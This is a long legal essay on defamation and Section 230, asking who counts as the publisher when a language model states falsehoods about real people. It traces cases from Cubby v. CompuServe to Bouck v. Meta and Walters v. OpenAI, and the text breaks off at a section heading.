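# Who counts as the publisher when a language model states damaging falsehoods about real people

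## Defamation, publishers, distributors and platforms: the rules before chatbots

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company. Libel is defamation in writing. Courts developed the rules over centuries in which one person wrote a statement, another chose to print it and a third sold the paper, and each person's liability depends on which role they played. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also produce statements about real people, and some of those statements falsely attribute crimes to them.

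Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 over an answer from its search engine Bing, which used ChatGPT to generate answers. Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and attributed to him the other man's eighteen-year prison sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration, according to Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, and by October 2025 the docket showed no outcome. So no judge had ruled on whether Microsoft was the author of the false statement, its publisher, or only its distributor.

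### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States a claimant, the person who sues, generally has to establish five things:

1. A false statement of fact. "She stole from her clients" qualifies if it is untrue. "She is a dreadful lawyer" does not, since nobody can prove or disprove it.
2. That the statement is about the claimant. A name normally settles this, but a description will do if readers can work out the person from it.
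3. Publication, which in this field means communication to at least one person other than the subject. A private letter counts. If Battle alone had seen the Bing answer, he would have had no claim.
4. Fault on the part of whoever communicated it.
5. Harm, usually to reputation.

For most of its history, the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, did not require proof of fault in defamation cases. A newspaper that printed a damaging falsehood was liable unless it could prove the statement true, however careful it had been. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this for public officials in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, an elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper over errors in an advertisement and won $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that a public official cannot recover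 damages for a falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Actual malice does not require spite, only that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Court worried that critics who had to guarantee every factual claim would also withhold true statements they doubted they could prove in court. It also held that the *Times*'s failure to retract when Sullivan demanded it was not adequate evidence of actual malice. That reasoning suits a newspaper edition, which is finished once printed, better than a chatbot, which can repeat the accusation after a complaint.

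Later decisions extended the actual malice rule to public figures, and in 1974 the Court considered private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* A magazine had falsely linked Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, to communism. Gertz was active in civic groups and had written several books, but none of the prospective jurors at his trial had heard of him, and the Court treated him as a private person. It gave private people more protection because they have less access to the press to rebut a lie and have not volunteered for public scrutiny. States may therefore let private claimants win without proving actual malice, as long as they require proof of some fault. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable publisher would take.

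Juries in libel cases could traditionally presume damage from publication alone and award large sums. After *Gertz*, a claimant who proves only negligence can be compensated only for actual injury; presumed and punitive damages require actual malice. Actual injury is still a fairly broad category. It covers loss of standing in the community, humiliation and mental anguish, and the claimant need not put a dollar figure on them.

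A few people are famous enough to count as public figures for all purposes. More often, someone steps into one controversy and becomes a public figure only on that subject, known as a limited-purpose public figure. Much litigation about chatbots depends on whether the claimant is a public or private figure.

### The newspaper and the bookshop

Anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is ordinarily as liable as the person who first made it. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter counts as a publisher because it chose the letter and could have checked it, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the reader wrote it. Bookshops, newsstands and libraries sell or lend text that other people chose. They count as distributors and are liable only if they knew of the defamation or had reason to know.

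The constitutional argument for sparing booksellers from liability comes from an obscenity case. Eleazer Smith, 72, kept a bookshop in Los Angeles and received thirty days in jail for selling a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. He had never read it, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, but the city's ordinance punished possession in the shop whether or not the bookseller had read the book. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *Smith v. California* (1959). It reasoned that a bookseller who can be jailed for books he has not read will stock only those he has read. Since nobody can read very many, shops would carry fewer books, and the public would lose lawful books along with unlawful ones. Quoting a New Zealand judgment, the Court said such a rule would demand "so near an approach to omniscience".

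California had a reasonable argument that sellers of obscene books should be liable no matter how careful they were, as sellers of adulterated food are. The justices replied that the Constitution allows states to make grocers the strictest censors of their merchandise, but that its protection of speech and the press prevents the same rule for booksellers. They left much open, including whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate further.

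*Smith* was a criminal case, but a federal trial court in New York, the S.D.N.Y., later applied its reasoning to libel on a computer network. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. One forum, on journalism, carried a daily newsletter named Rumorville. An outside firm managed the forum, and the newsletter's publisher, which had no direct contract with CompuServe, uploaded each issue straight to subscribers. Robert Blanchard and his company Cubby were starting a rival gossip service. Rumorville called it a "new start-up scam" and said that a television station had "bounced" Blanchard. Blanchard and Cubby sued both CompuServe and the man behind the newsletter.

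In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), the judge called the service "an electronic, for-profit library". CompuServe had no more editorial control over the newsletter Rumorville than a newsstand has over its papers, and checking every publication for libel was no more feasible for it than for any other distributor. It could therefore be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. The plaintiffs, Blanchard and Cubby, had no evidence that it did, and they lost.

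This result was sensible, but it gave services an incentive not to check what they carried. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours strong protection for online services, points out that *Cubby* in effect set up a system of notice and takedown. Once somebody complained, the service had reason to know about the material and could be held liable for it.

Four years later, a second ruling made it much riskier for online services to review what their users posted. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service with at least two million subscribers, wrote on its "Money Talk" board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed criminal fraud in a stock offering. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened postings for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages.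 In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, held that this marketing and control over content made Prodigy a publisher.

Justice Stuart Ain said that he agreed with *Cubby* and that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops. But Prodigy had chosen to exercise editorial control, so it had to accept the burdens along with the benefits. Ain rejected Prodigy's objection that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. He answered the fear that services would now stop moderating altogether by saying that the market would presumably compensate them for the extra control and risk.

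Stratton Oakmont won only on the question of whether Prodigy was a publisher, though Quartz (2026) describes the case as a win for the brokerage. The parties settled in October 1995, before any trial on the libel itself, and Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit. It also agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995).

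### Section 230 and the case of the Oklahoma T-shirts

By then Congress was already working on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law sought to undo *Stratton Oakmont*, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), and one of its sponsors, Representative Chris Cox, argued against the ruling on the House floor. Under its key provision in the U.S. Code, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (in everyday words, a platform) counts as "the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. An information content provider is anyone responsible, wholly or partly, for creating or developing the information. The heading above the provision refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening. A platform could now delete some posts without becoming liable for the ones it missed.

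The sentence mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, which left open whether a service that knew about a libel and left it up still faced the bookshop rule. Kenneth Zeran had a very sympathetic case for holding such a service liable. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran could not change the number because he ran a business from it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post but said that AOL did not print retractions. New posts appeared over the following days. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes, and then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the message on air and urged listeners to call.

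Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts, refusing a retraction and failing to screen for repeats. He argued that Section 230 had abolished only publisher liability, so AOL was still liable as a distributor, as a bookseller would be after receiving a complaint. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997).

The court relied partly on the meaning of "publisher". It reasoned that only someone who publishes a statement can commit defamation, so a distributor must be a kind of publisher, held to a more lenient standard. When Congress used the word "publisher", it therefore covered both. The court added that a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is exactly the decision a publisher makes.

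The rest of the answer concerns incentives, which come up in nearly every later argument about notice. Suppose a platform becomes liable once someone tells it that a post is defamatory. For each complaint, it must quickly investigate the facts, make a legal judgment and decide whether to run the risk. Because it can be sued for keeping a post but not for deleting it, it will tend to delete whatever people complain about, true or false. Complaining is free, so anyone who dislikes what another person wrote can get it removed by "notifying" the platform. The platform would also do better not to screen its own pages, because screening would uncover more libels and give it knowledge that claimants could use against it.

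I find that hard to fault as a prediction about message boards, but as a reading of the statute it has always had critics. Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* argues that courts have applied the provision far more broadly than lawmakers intended, and Zeran's own point, that Congress could have written "distributor" and did not, has some merit. The U.S. Supreme Court declined his request to hear the case, according to the Free Speech Center's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)*. The ruling remains central and appears in the Daily Journal's *Major court cases over the past 30 years involving Section 230* (2026).

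The court wrote that the immunity did not mean "the original culpable party who posts defamatory messages would escape accountability", a sentence that got little attention for 25 years. In Zeran's case, that party was a person whose identity nobody knew, and Zeran never sued them.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood about a person

Developers train a language model to predict text. The training program shows the model a passage, has it guess the next word or piece of a word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers toward the right guess. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of writing, and the finished model consists of those numbers. To produce an answer, the software calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again.

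A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, without looking up a record of the person it describes. For a president or a film star, the training text repeats the same facts thousands of times, so the likeliest continuation is usually correct. The training text may mention a local businessman three times or not at all, and the likeliest continuation then follows what documents of that kind tend to contain. A summary of a lawsuit about an organisation's money, for example, tends to include an accusation against somebody. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl received a ChatGPT answer saying that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding and embezzling funds from the Second Amendment Foundation. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either. Output that states as fact something neither true nor supported by its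 sources is usually called hallucination. It reads as fluently as a correct answer because fluency and accuracy come from the same prediction process, and fluency is much easier to learn.

Shared names cause a different sort of error, in which the facts are real but belong to someone else. This happened with the two Battles, whose first names differ only in the order of two letters. Lambert, who advises news organisations, imagines a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and gets the arrest record of another player with the same name.

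Many current systems search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the model's input. This helps a good deal because the model can copy from those pages, but it can also produce falsehoods that no page contains. For example, one page might describe a roofing company and another might report that the state has sued several other roofers for fraud. A summary that says the company was sued would be false, although both pages are accurate. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its ordinary search results, uses retrieved pages in this way.

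### Where the old roles stop fitting

In *Cubby*, the newsletter's publisher had signed a contract accepting "total responsibility for the contents", and in *Zeran*, a prankster had typed the posts. When a chatbot produces an accusation, the user has typed only a question, and the people whose writing was used to train the model wrote other sentences. If the company that runs the model is not responsible for the accusation, it is hard to name anybody who is. Whether Section 230 shields the company anyway is a separate question. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer conclude that it does not.

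Every copy of a newspaper edition carries the same words, so the person they describe can read them, and a correction can reach roughly the same readers. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, because the software chooses among likely continuations with some randomness. An accusation may therefore exist only in one stranger's chat history. Its subject may never hear of it, and if he does, he needs that stranger's copy to prove publication. Notice also works differently. A bookseller who learns that a book is libellous can take it off the shelf, but a company that learns of a false sentence may have no stored copy to remove, and its model can generate a paraphrase later.

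Fault is the hardest of the five elements to apply to chatbots. Both American standards depend on what a person knew or how careful they were. *Gertz* limited its holding to falsehoods whose content would warn "a reasonably prudent editor or broadcaster" of the danger to someone's reputation, and did not decide other cases. No editor reads a chatbot's sentence before it reaches the user, so its content warns no one. A court could decide that nobody was at fault, or it could ask whether the company took reasonable care when it built, tested and labelled the system.

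Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Gertz*, argued that a publisher who circulates a falsehood is never without fault in any meaningful way, since nobody required him to publish it. His colleagues rejected that view for newspapers because they feared self-censorship, and companies that run models can make the same argument about a larger volume of text. If 60,000 messages a day were too many for Prodigy to read, a popular chatbot's output is too. A company facing liability for every error might block its model from discussing named people at all, and users would lose true answers along with false ones, much as Smith's customers would have lost the lawful books.

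The claimant can reply that Smith, the bookseller, did not write the novel he sold. A chatbot company selects the training text, writes the instructions its model runs under and filters the output, which is far more control than Prodigy had over "Money Talk". I think this is the stronger side of the argument, but it shows only that the company is not a bookshop. It doesn't settle how much care the company owes, or to whom. Lambert lists several related questions as unsettled: what happens when many people receive the output, when others repeat it, when the reader believes it, when the subject has already told the company that it is false, and when the subject can identify money he lost.

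## Does Section 230 protect the company that runs the model?

In the United States, if Section 230 covers a sentence that a chatbot generates, a libel claim against the company fails before any court considers how much care the company owed, even if the sentence is false, damaging and carelessly produced. Congress wrote the provision in 1996 with message boards in mind, and most of the case law concerns posts that users typed. Whether it covers sentences that software composes depends on one phrase in the statute, which judges have so far applied to a roommate-matching site, search results and a map that listed fake locksmiths.

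### Three questions a court asks

Judges read Section 230(c)(1) to protect a company only if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else ("another information content provider") provided the information. The company must prove all three because Section 230 is an affirmative defence, as a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California noted in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A claimant can therefore survive an early motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put any one of the three in doubt.

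A company that runs a chatbot over the internet almost certainly provides an interactive computer service, which the U.S. Code defines as any information service, system or access software provider that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Access software includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes much of what a chatbot does. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley suggest that a model running entirely on one person's laptop might fall outside the definition. They add that a developer could bring it within the definition with a trivial change, such as having the model check the time on a remote server.

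A libel claim also nearly always treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, because the claimant has to prove publication. Other kinds of claim can avoid this. In 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over Instagram because the state alleged harm from Meta's own conduct in designing the service to exploit children's vulnerabilities and misleading the public about its safety. Eric Goldman, a law professor, complained in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) that a court that reinterprets a 1996 statute from scratch, after more than a thousand decisions, is usually trying to reach a particular outcome. Even if the court was right, its reasoning is of little use to someone whose complaint is about what a sentence says.

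The remaining question is who provided the information, and whether Section 230 protects generated text depends on the answer. Section 230(f)(3) defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One statement can therefore have two providers, and a service that helped to create it loses protection even if a user started it. Read literally, "in part" would leave very little protection, since a site that corrects a spelling mistake in a post has created part of it. Courts have avoided that result by asking what the service contributed.

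### Roommates, snippets and map pins

The leading answer comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states. The site matched people who had a room with people who wanted one. To join, subscribers had to use menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then what they would accept in a housemate. Two fair-housing groups argued that this broke housing discrimination laws. The site also offered an empty box for additional comments, where some subscribers ruled out housemates of a particular race or religion.

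The court held that the company had no protection for the menus, because it had helped to develop the alleged discrimination by writing the questions, requiring answers and using them to decide who saw which listing. It kept its protection for what subscribers wrote in the box, because it had not told them what to write. Under this test, a service becomes a provider of the content when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Fixing grammar or cutting for length does not count. The judges gave the example of a user who writes that a named person did not steal the artwork. If the site's editor deletes the word "not", the editor has supplied the accusation and has no immunity for it.

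Much of the argument about "neutral tools" also comes from *Roommates*. If somebody types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine, the company that runs it has not developed any discrimination, because its software handles every query in the same way and the user supplied the unlawful criterion. Losing Section 230 protection means only that a court goes on to consider the claim, and the site in *Roommates* won four years later, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

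Two appeals courts have applied these ideas to software that condenses other people's material. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found a result that showed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name, separated by an ellipsis. The phrase belonged to a different case in the same collection of Texas rulings, and O'Kroley's own case had nothing to do with children. He sued. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit accepted that one might regard the automatic snippet as separate content, but it ruled for Google because every word came from the page the result linked to.

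*Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019) applied Section 230 to information that search engines had converted, not just quoted. Legitimate locksmiths alleged that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were filling their results with scam firms that pretended to be local. When a scam firm's website gave only a rough location, such as a city or an area code, the search engines converted it into a pin at an exact spot on the map. The locksmiths argued that the search engines had invented the exact spot. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the pins derived from information the scammers had supplied and that a neutral algorithm had done the conversion for both honest and dishonest firms.

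Both decisions help a company that runs a model, the locksmith case more so, because the software there produced a detail that no third party had typed. But neither court considered a program that generates its own sentence stating something the source did not say. In O'Kroley, readers could see the ellipsis and click through to the page.

### The argument over generated text

In the 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, Eugene Volokh's case against immunity begins with the statement as a whole. When a chatbot reports that a radio host embezzled money, the information at issue is that accusation, and if no document contains it, no other provider supplied it. The model learned its vocabulary and phrasing from other people's writing, but those people did not provide the accusation, just as a newspaper does not provide the threat in a ransom note made from its cut-out letters. Volokh also rejects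 the defense that no person chose the words. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his reply that courts have long allowed libel claims over errors in the design or operation of machines, although no human meant to communicate the statement.

Matt Perault, then head of a technology-policy centre at the University of North Carolina, reached the same legal conclusion in early 2023 but did not welcome it. He expected companies without protection to restrict what their products would discuss, and he worried about what lawsuits would cost smaller firms.

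Senator Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 together, told the *Washington Post* in March 2023 that it should not cover chatbots. Cox had written in a 2022 retrospective for the CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, that "content creators should be liable for any illegal content they create". That essay does not mention AI, and courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after voting on it. Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark during the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023 has a firmer basis in the statute's text. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which would be "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that this is not protected. His words closely follow the statute's list of what access software does. But he was testing a lawyer's position from the bench,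 and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known argument for protection on the website Techdirt in March 2023. She argued that a chatbot produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and that its output derives from text that third parties wrote. Courts have protected search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, which also come from software that predicts or condenses, and in her view a language model differs from them only in degree. The statutory definition supports her to some extent. Congress expected that a protected service might "digest" content, which usually means putting it into other words, and the word would have little purpose if a service lost its protection by doing so.

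Critics can answer that the definition determines only who counts as a service, and that a company can both provide a service and create some of its content, as Roommates.com did. The argument from prompts has another weakness, because a user who asks what a lawsuit is about supplies only a topic, and the accusation first appears in the model's reply. Miers's case is much stronger when the model summarizes an identifiable page.

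Most academic writing favours the critics. *Unsettled Law* (2024) suggests that ChatGPT, the search service Perplexity and Google's AI Overview may be the speakers. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) reports a scholarly consensus that language models are not platforms and should not have platforms' defences, and lists Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley among those who agree. That simplifies the position of these three, who think immunity is unlikely for many outputs of a basic model but expect the answer to depend on the system's design and the particular output.

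In "Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?", Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley place systems on a spectrum between a search engine and what they call a creative engine. A system that can only assemble exact quotations sits at the search end and probably keeps its Section 230 immunity. However, they found a case where Google answered a question about what to do when someone has a seizure with a medical site's list of things *not* to do. Every word came from the site, but Google's selection created the dangerous meaning, and they doubt that a court would extend immunity to it.

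Systems that retrieve web pages and summarize them fall in between, since they draw on third-party sources but can add claims of their own. The links beside the summary may make those claims seem better supported than they are. A 2023 audit of generative search engines found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. Systems have improved since then, but any sentences that remain unsupported raise the same legal problem.

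A company may weaken its claim to Section 230 by shaping its model more carefully. Developers make models safer partly by paying contractors to write model answers and rate outputs. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that this makes the developer look more like a company creating speech for its own site, whereas ratings that users volunteer may count as third-party content. Congress passed Section 230 after the court in *Stratton Oakmont* treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated posts. A court that applied the three authors' reasoning strictly would create a similar incentive against making models safer.

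### Recommendations and advertisements

Since 2024 federal courts have ruled on two neighbouring technologies, the algorithms that recommend posts and the generative tools that write advertisements.

Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had put a video of it in her feed. In 2022 a trial judge in Pennsylvania dismissed her mother's suit, holding that Section 230 barred it. The Third Circuit revived most of the suit in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The U.S. Supreme Court had recently said, in a case about state regulation of social media, that a platform's curation of posts can be its own expression under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, and not the "information provided by another" that Section 230 covers.

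*Anderson*'s step from the First Amendment to Section 230 is open to a serious objection. Publishers choose which of other people's words to carry, and the statute protects services against claims that treat them as publishers. A newspaper's choice of letters is its own expression, but its readers still wrote the letters. *Anderson* matters for chatbots mainly by comparison, because a court that treats the selection of someone else's video as the company's speech is very unlikely to decide otherwise about a sentence that the company's software composed.

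The California cases about Meta's advertising tools come closer to generated libel. Investors bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a penny stock, after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that led to WhatsApp groups run by fraudsters. One advertisement appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, offering stock tips. The share price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the investors sued Meta, claiming losses of more than $300 million.

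Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss their case, *Bouck v. Meta*, in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, published long extracts from his order as *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's software to pick layouts, recombine pictures and text, and, through a tool called Advantage+ Creative, generate new text and images. They counted at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advertisement. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns", it produced that advertisement and several others with new wording, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income.

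Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraud came from the scammers. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". A jury could find on those allegations that Meta had contributed materially to the illegality, because the false statements were what made the advertisements illegal.

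Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth*, a case about the same kind of scam, on the same day. The scammers had used the names and photographs of the plaintiffs, who were financial advisers, and invented quotations from them, so the advisers resemble libel claimants more than the investors do. But they alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements more widely. Seeborg held that this was facilitation through content-neutral tools and that the scammers alone had chosen to misrepresent the advisers. He allowed the advisers to amend their complaint. Their amplification argument would probably have fared better under *Anderson*, but that is a Third Circuit decision and does not bind judges in California.

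In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Goldman writes that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 protects a model's verbatim copying but not anything new it generates. Rebecca Tushnet, another law professor, noted in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) that Seeborg had easily found participation in the illegality, and thought that company boards should worry. The law firm Katten was calmer in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), noting that the judge had taken the allegations as true, had made no findings of fact, and could not bind other courts.

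Seeborg then dismissed the case without prejudice for a different reason. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), decided in June in the Northern District of California, he held that if Meta had made the false statements, the suit was in substance a securities-fraud class action, which a 1998 federal statute bars plaintiffs from bringing under state law. A colleague dismissed two similar suits in July. Goldman calls this a "switcheroo", in which the theory that gets a plaintiff around Section 230 defeats the underlying claim. Securities law poses no such problem for a libel claimant, and showing that the company composed the sentence both defeats the immunity and helps to prove that the company published it.

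*Bouck* also touched on knowledge, which matters for fault in libel. Meta had said that it did not know what the advertisements contained because software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg found this "confounding" and held that a company cannot disclaim knowledge by giving the task to a program. He thought Meta might have acquired knowledge when a scammer asked the tool for the advertisement. Goldman objected that the judge had not addressed the hard question of when a machine can be said to know anything. His objection has force, and a rule that a company knows whatever its software processes would make nearly every chatbot libel a knowing one.

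### One accusation in five versions

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that Daniel Marsh, an imaginary dentist in Duluth, billed insurers for work he never did. Whether Section 230 protects the company that runs the chatbot depends on how the chatbot came to produce the statement.

Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reported the fraud, and the chatbot quotes the report word for word with a link. The newspaper provided the information, so O'Kroley's case points to immunity for the company. Marsh can sue the newspaper. The company could still lose its protection if the chatbot quoted selectively, for instance by leaving out a later line in which the insurer withdrew the allegation, because the selection would then create the misleading impression.

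**Faithful paraphrase.** The chatbot summarises the same report in its own words and adds nothing. Under Goldman's reading of *Bouck*, the company loses because the text is new. Under the *Roommates* test it should win, because the newspaper supplied everything that damages Marsh and the rewording contributed nothing to the illegality. The locksmith decision also favours the company, since turning a rough address into a map pin likewise changes only the form of the information. The *Roommates* approach seems better. *Bouck* concerned newly generated false promises, so Seeborg did not need to decide whether Section 230 protects a rewording that adds no new meaning.

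**Merger of two people.** Another Daniel Marsh, a dentist in Tampa, did commit the fraud, and a newspaper reported it accurately. The chatbot says that Daniel Marsh of Duluth did it. Third parties supplied the information about each man, and the company can cite O'Kroley, whose name also appeared beside another person's offence. But the only false part of the sentence is the link between the Duluth man and the Tampa crime, which no third party made. This looks like the editor who deletes "not", and the company should lose. A court could reasonably hesitate if the output only listed both men's pages one after the other.

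The case for immunity is weakest when the model invents an accusation that has no source. If no page accuses any Daniel Marsh of anything, the company would have to argue that the millions of authors behind the training text jointly provided the model's claim that he committed fraud. The company bears the burden of proof, and it cannot name one author who wrote that claim.

**A libel the user asked for.** If a user types that Marsh faked his X-rays and asks the model to tidy the text into a review, the user provided the accusation and the software did roughly what a spelling checker does. If the user asks for "something damaging about Daniel Marsh" and the model produces the faked X-rays, the damaging detail came from the company's software, as in the Reuters experiment. Many real requests will fall between these two, where the user supplies a vague suspicion and the model adds the dates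 and the number of patients. Under *Roommates*, a court would go through the text detail by detail, and the company might be immune for one clause but not the next.

Readers often cannot tell which version it is from the chatbot's answer alone, and neither can Marsh. He would need the company's records of what its system retrieved and what the user typed, and courts normally order a company to hand over such records only after the claim has survived a motion to dismiss.

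### A defence to liability

So it matters a good deal when a company can appeal. In American federal courts, a party normally gets one appeal, after the final judgment. If a judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case, the defendant goes through disclosure of documents, depositions and perhaps a trial before a higher court reviews the mistake. A narrow exception covers rulings that conclusively settle an important issue, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Immunity from suit qualifies because an appeal after the trial cannot restore the right to avoid one.

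Meta tried to use this exception in litigation that combines thousands of suits over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on young people. The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some claims but had let others proceed. Three Ninth Circuit judges dismissed Meta's appeal on 10 August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), case number 24-7032. They held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, so Meta must wait for a final judgment before it can appeal.

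Meta's best argument relied on the text of Section 230(e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that because the second half already protects against liability, the first half must add something more, such as a right not to face the suit at all. The court replied that the sentence only sets out which state laws the federal law overrides, and that legislators often repeat themselves for safety. It also noted that the sentence was absent from the original House version, and that the conference report described the changes that added it as "minor modifications", which would be an odd way to describe a new right to avoid trial. The judges added that Congress says so when it wants to grant immunity from suit, and pointed to a statute that expressly spares certain defendants the cost and burden of litigation.

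EFF, a digital-rights organisation, called the result absurd and argued that it contradicts the statute's text and policy goals and the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions. The court admitted that it had sometimes used the phrase "immunity from suit", but said it had never had to decide the point. The Tenth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2016. EFF reasonably worries that a small service with a good defence may settle because it cannot afford three years of litigation.

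The ruling gives claimants in chatbot libel cases more bargaining power in federal courts in the western states, where many AI companies have their headquarters. A trial judge can still dismiss a weak claim at the start. But if the judge finds a factual dispute over who supplied the accusation, the company must let the claimant examine its systems before it can appeal as of right. Such disputes would often arise in the merger and user-request versions of Marsh's case. State courts have their own rules on appeals. Massachusetts let Meta appeal early on Section 230 in the Instagram case, but Meta lost.

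### What chatbot defendants have argued, and what Congress has done

The two best-known American chatbot libel suits have produced no ruling on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host's case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 on ordinary libel grounds. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely linked him to sexual assault and other crimes. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit in November 2025, and the court refused in July 2026. Google based its motion on damages, publication and actual malice, not Section 230 (Adams, 2026). It also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. The issue may have come up in some smaller case, since state trial courts leave many of their orders unpublished.

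Google's decision to leave Section 230 out of its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case is notable, because it has relied on the law for years and used it to win O'Kroley's case. Its lawyers may have thought the argument was weak for sentences that appear on no web page, or may not have wanted to risk the first ruling against that argument. Google could still raise Section 230, because a defendant usually states its affirmative defences in its answer to the complaint, which comes after a motion to dismiss fails.

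In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed protection from claims over conduct that involved the service using or providing generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its wording covered much more than chatbots. A social network that used a model to translate a user's libellous post would arguably have lost protection for the post, even though the user had written every accusation in it.

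Section 230 had no exclusion for AI in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit listed the areas of law the statute leaves alone: federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and certain sex-trafficking claims. Some senators have proposed repealing Section 230 entirely after a delay. Repeal would make it moot whether the statute covers generated text, but it would also remove the protection for message boards. Any bill still pending lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

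Both sides can also cite the 2023 bill in court. Its sponsors presented it as a clarification, but Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley observe that the need for a bill suggests that AI might otherwise be protected. Judges seldom give a failed bill much weight, since legislators may reject a proposal because they oppose it or because they think existing law already has the same effect.

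## Walters v. OpenAI: a falsehood that its only reader did not believe

Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 5 June 2023. It was apparently the first libel suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The court decided the case under ordinary libel law. By then both sides had taken sworn testimony and recovered the full chat logs, so we can trace the false statement almost minute by minute.

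### Ninety minutes with a chatbot

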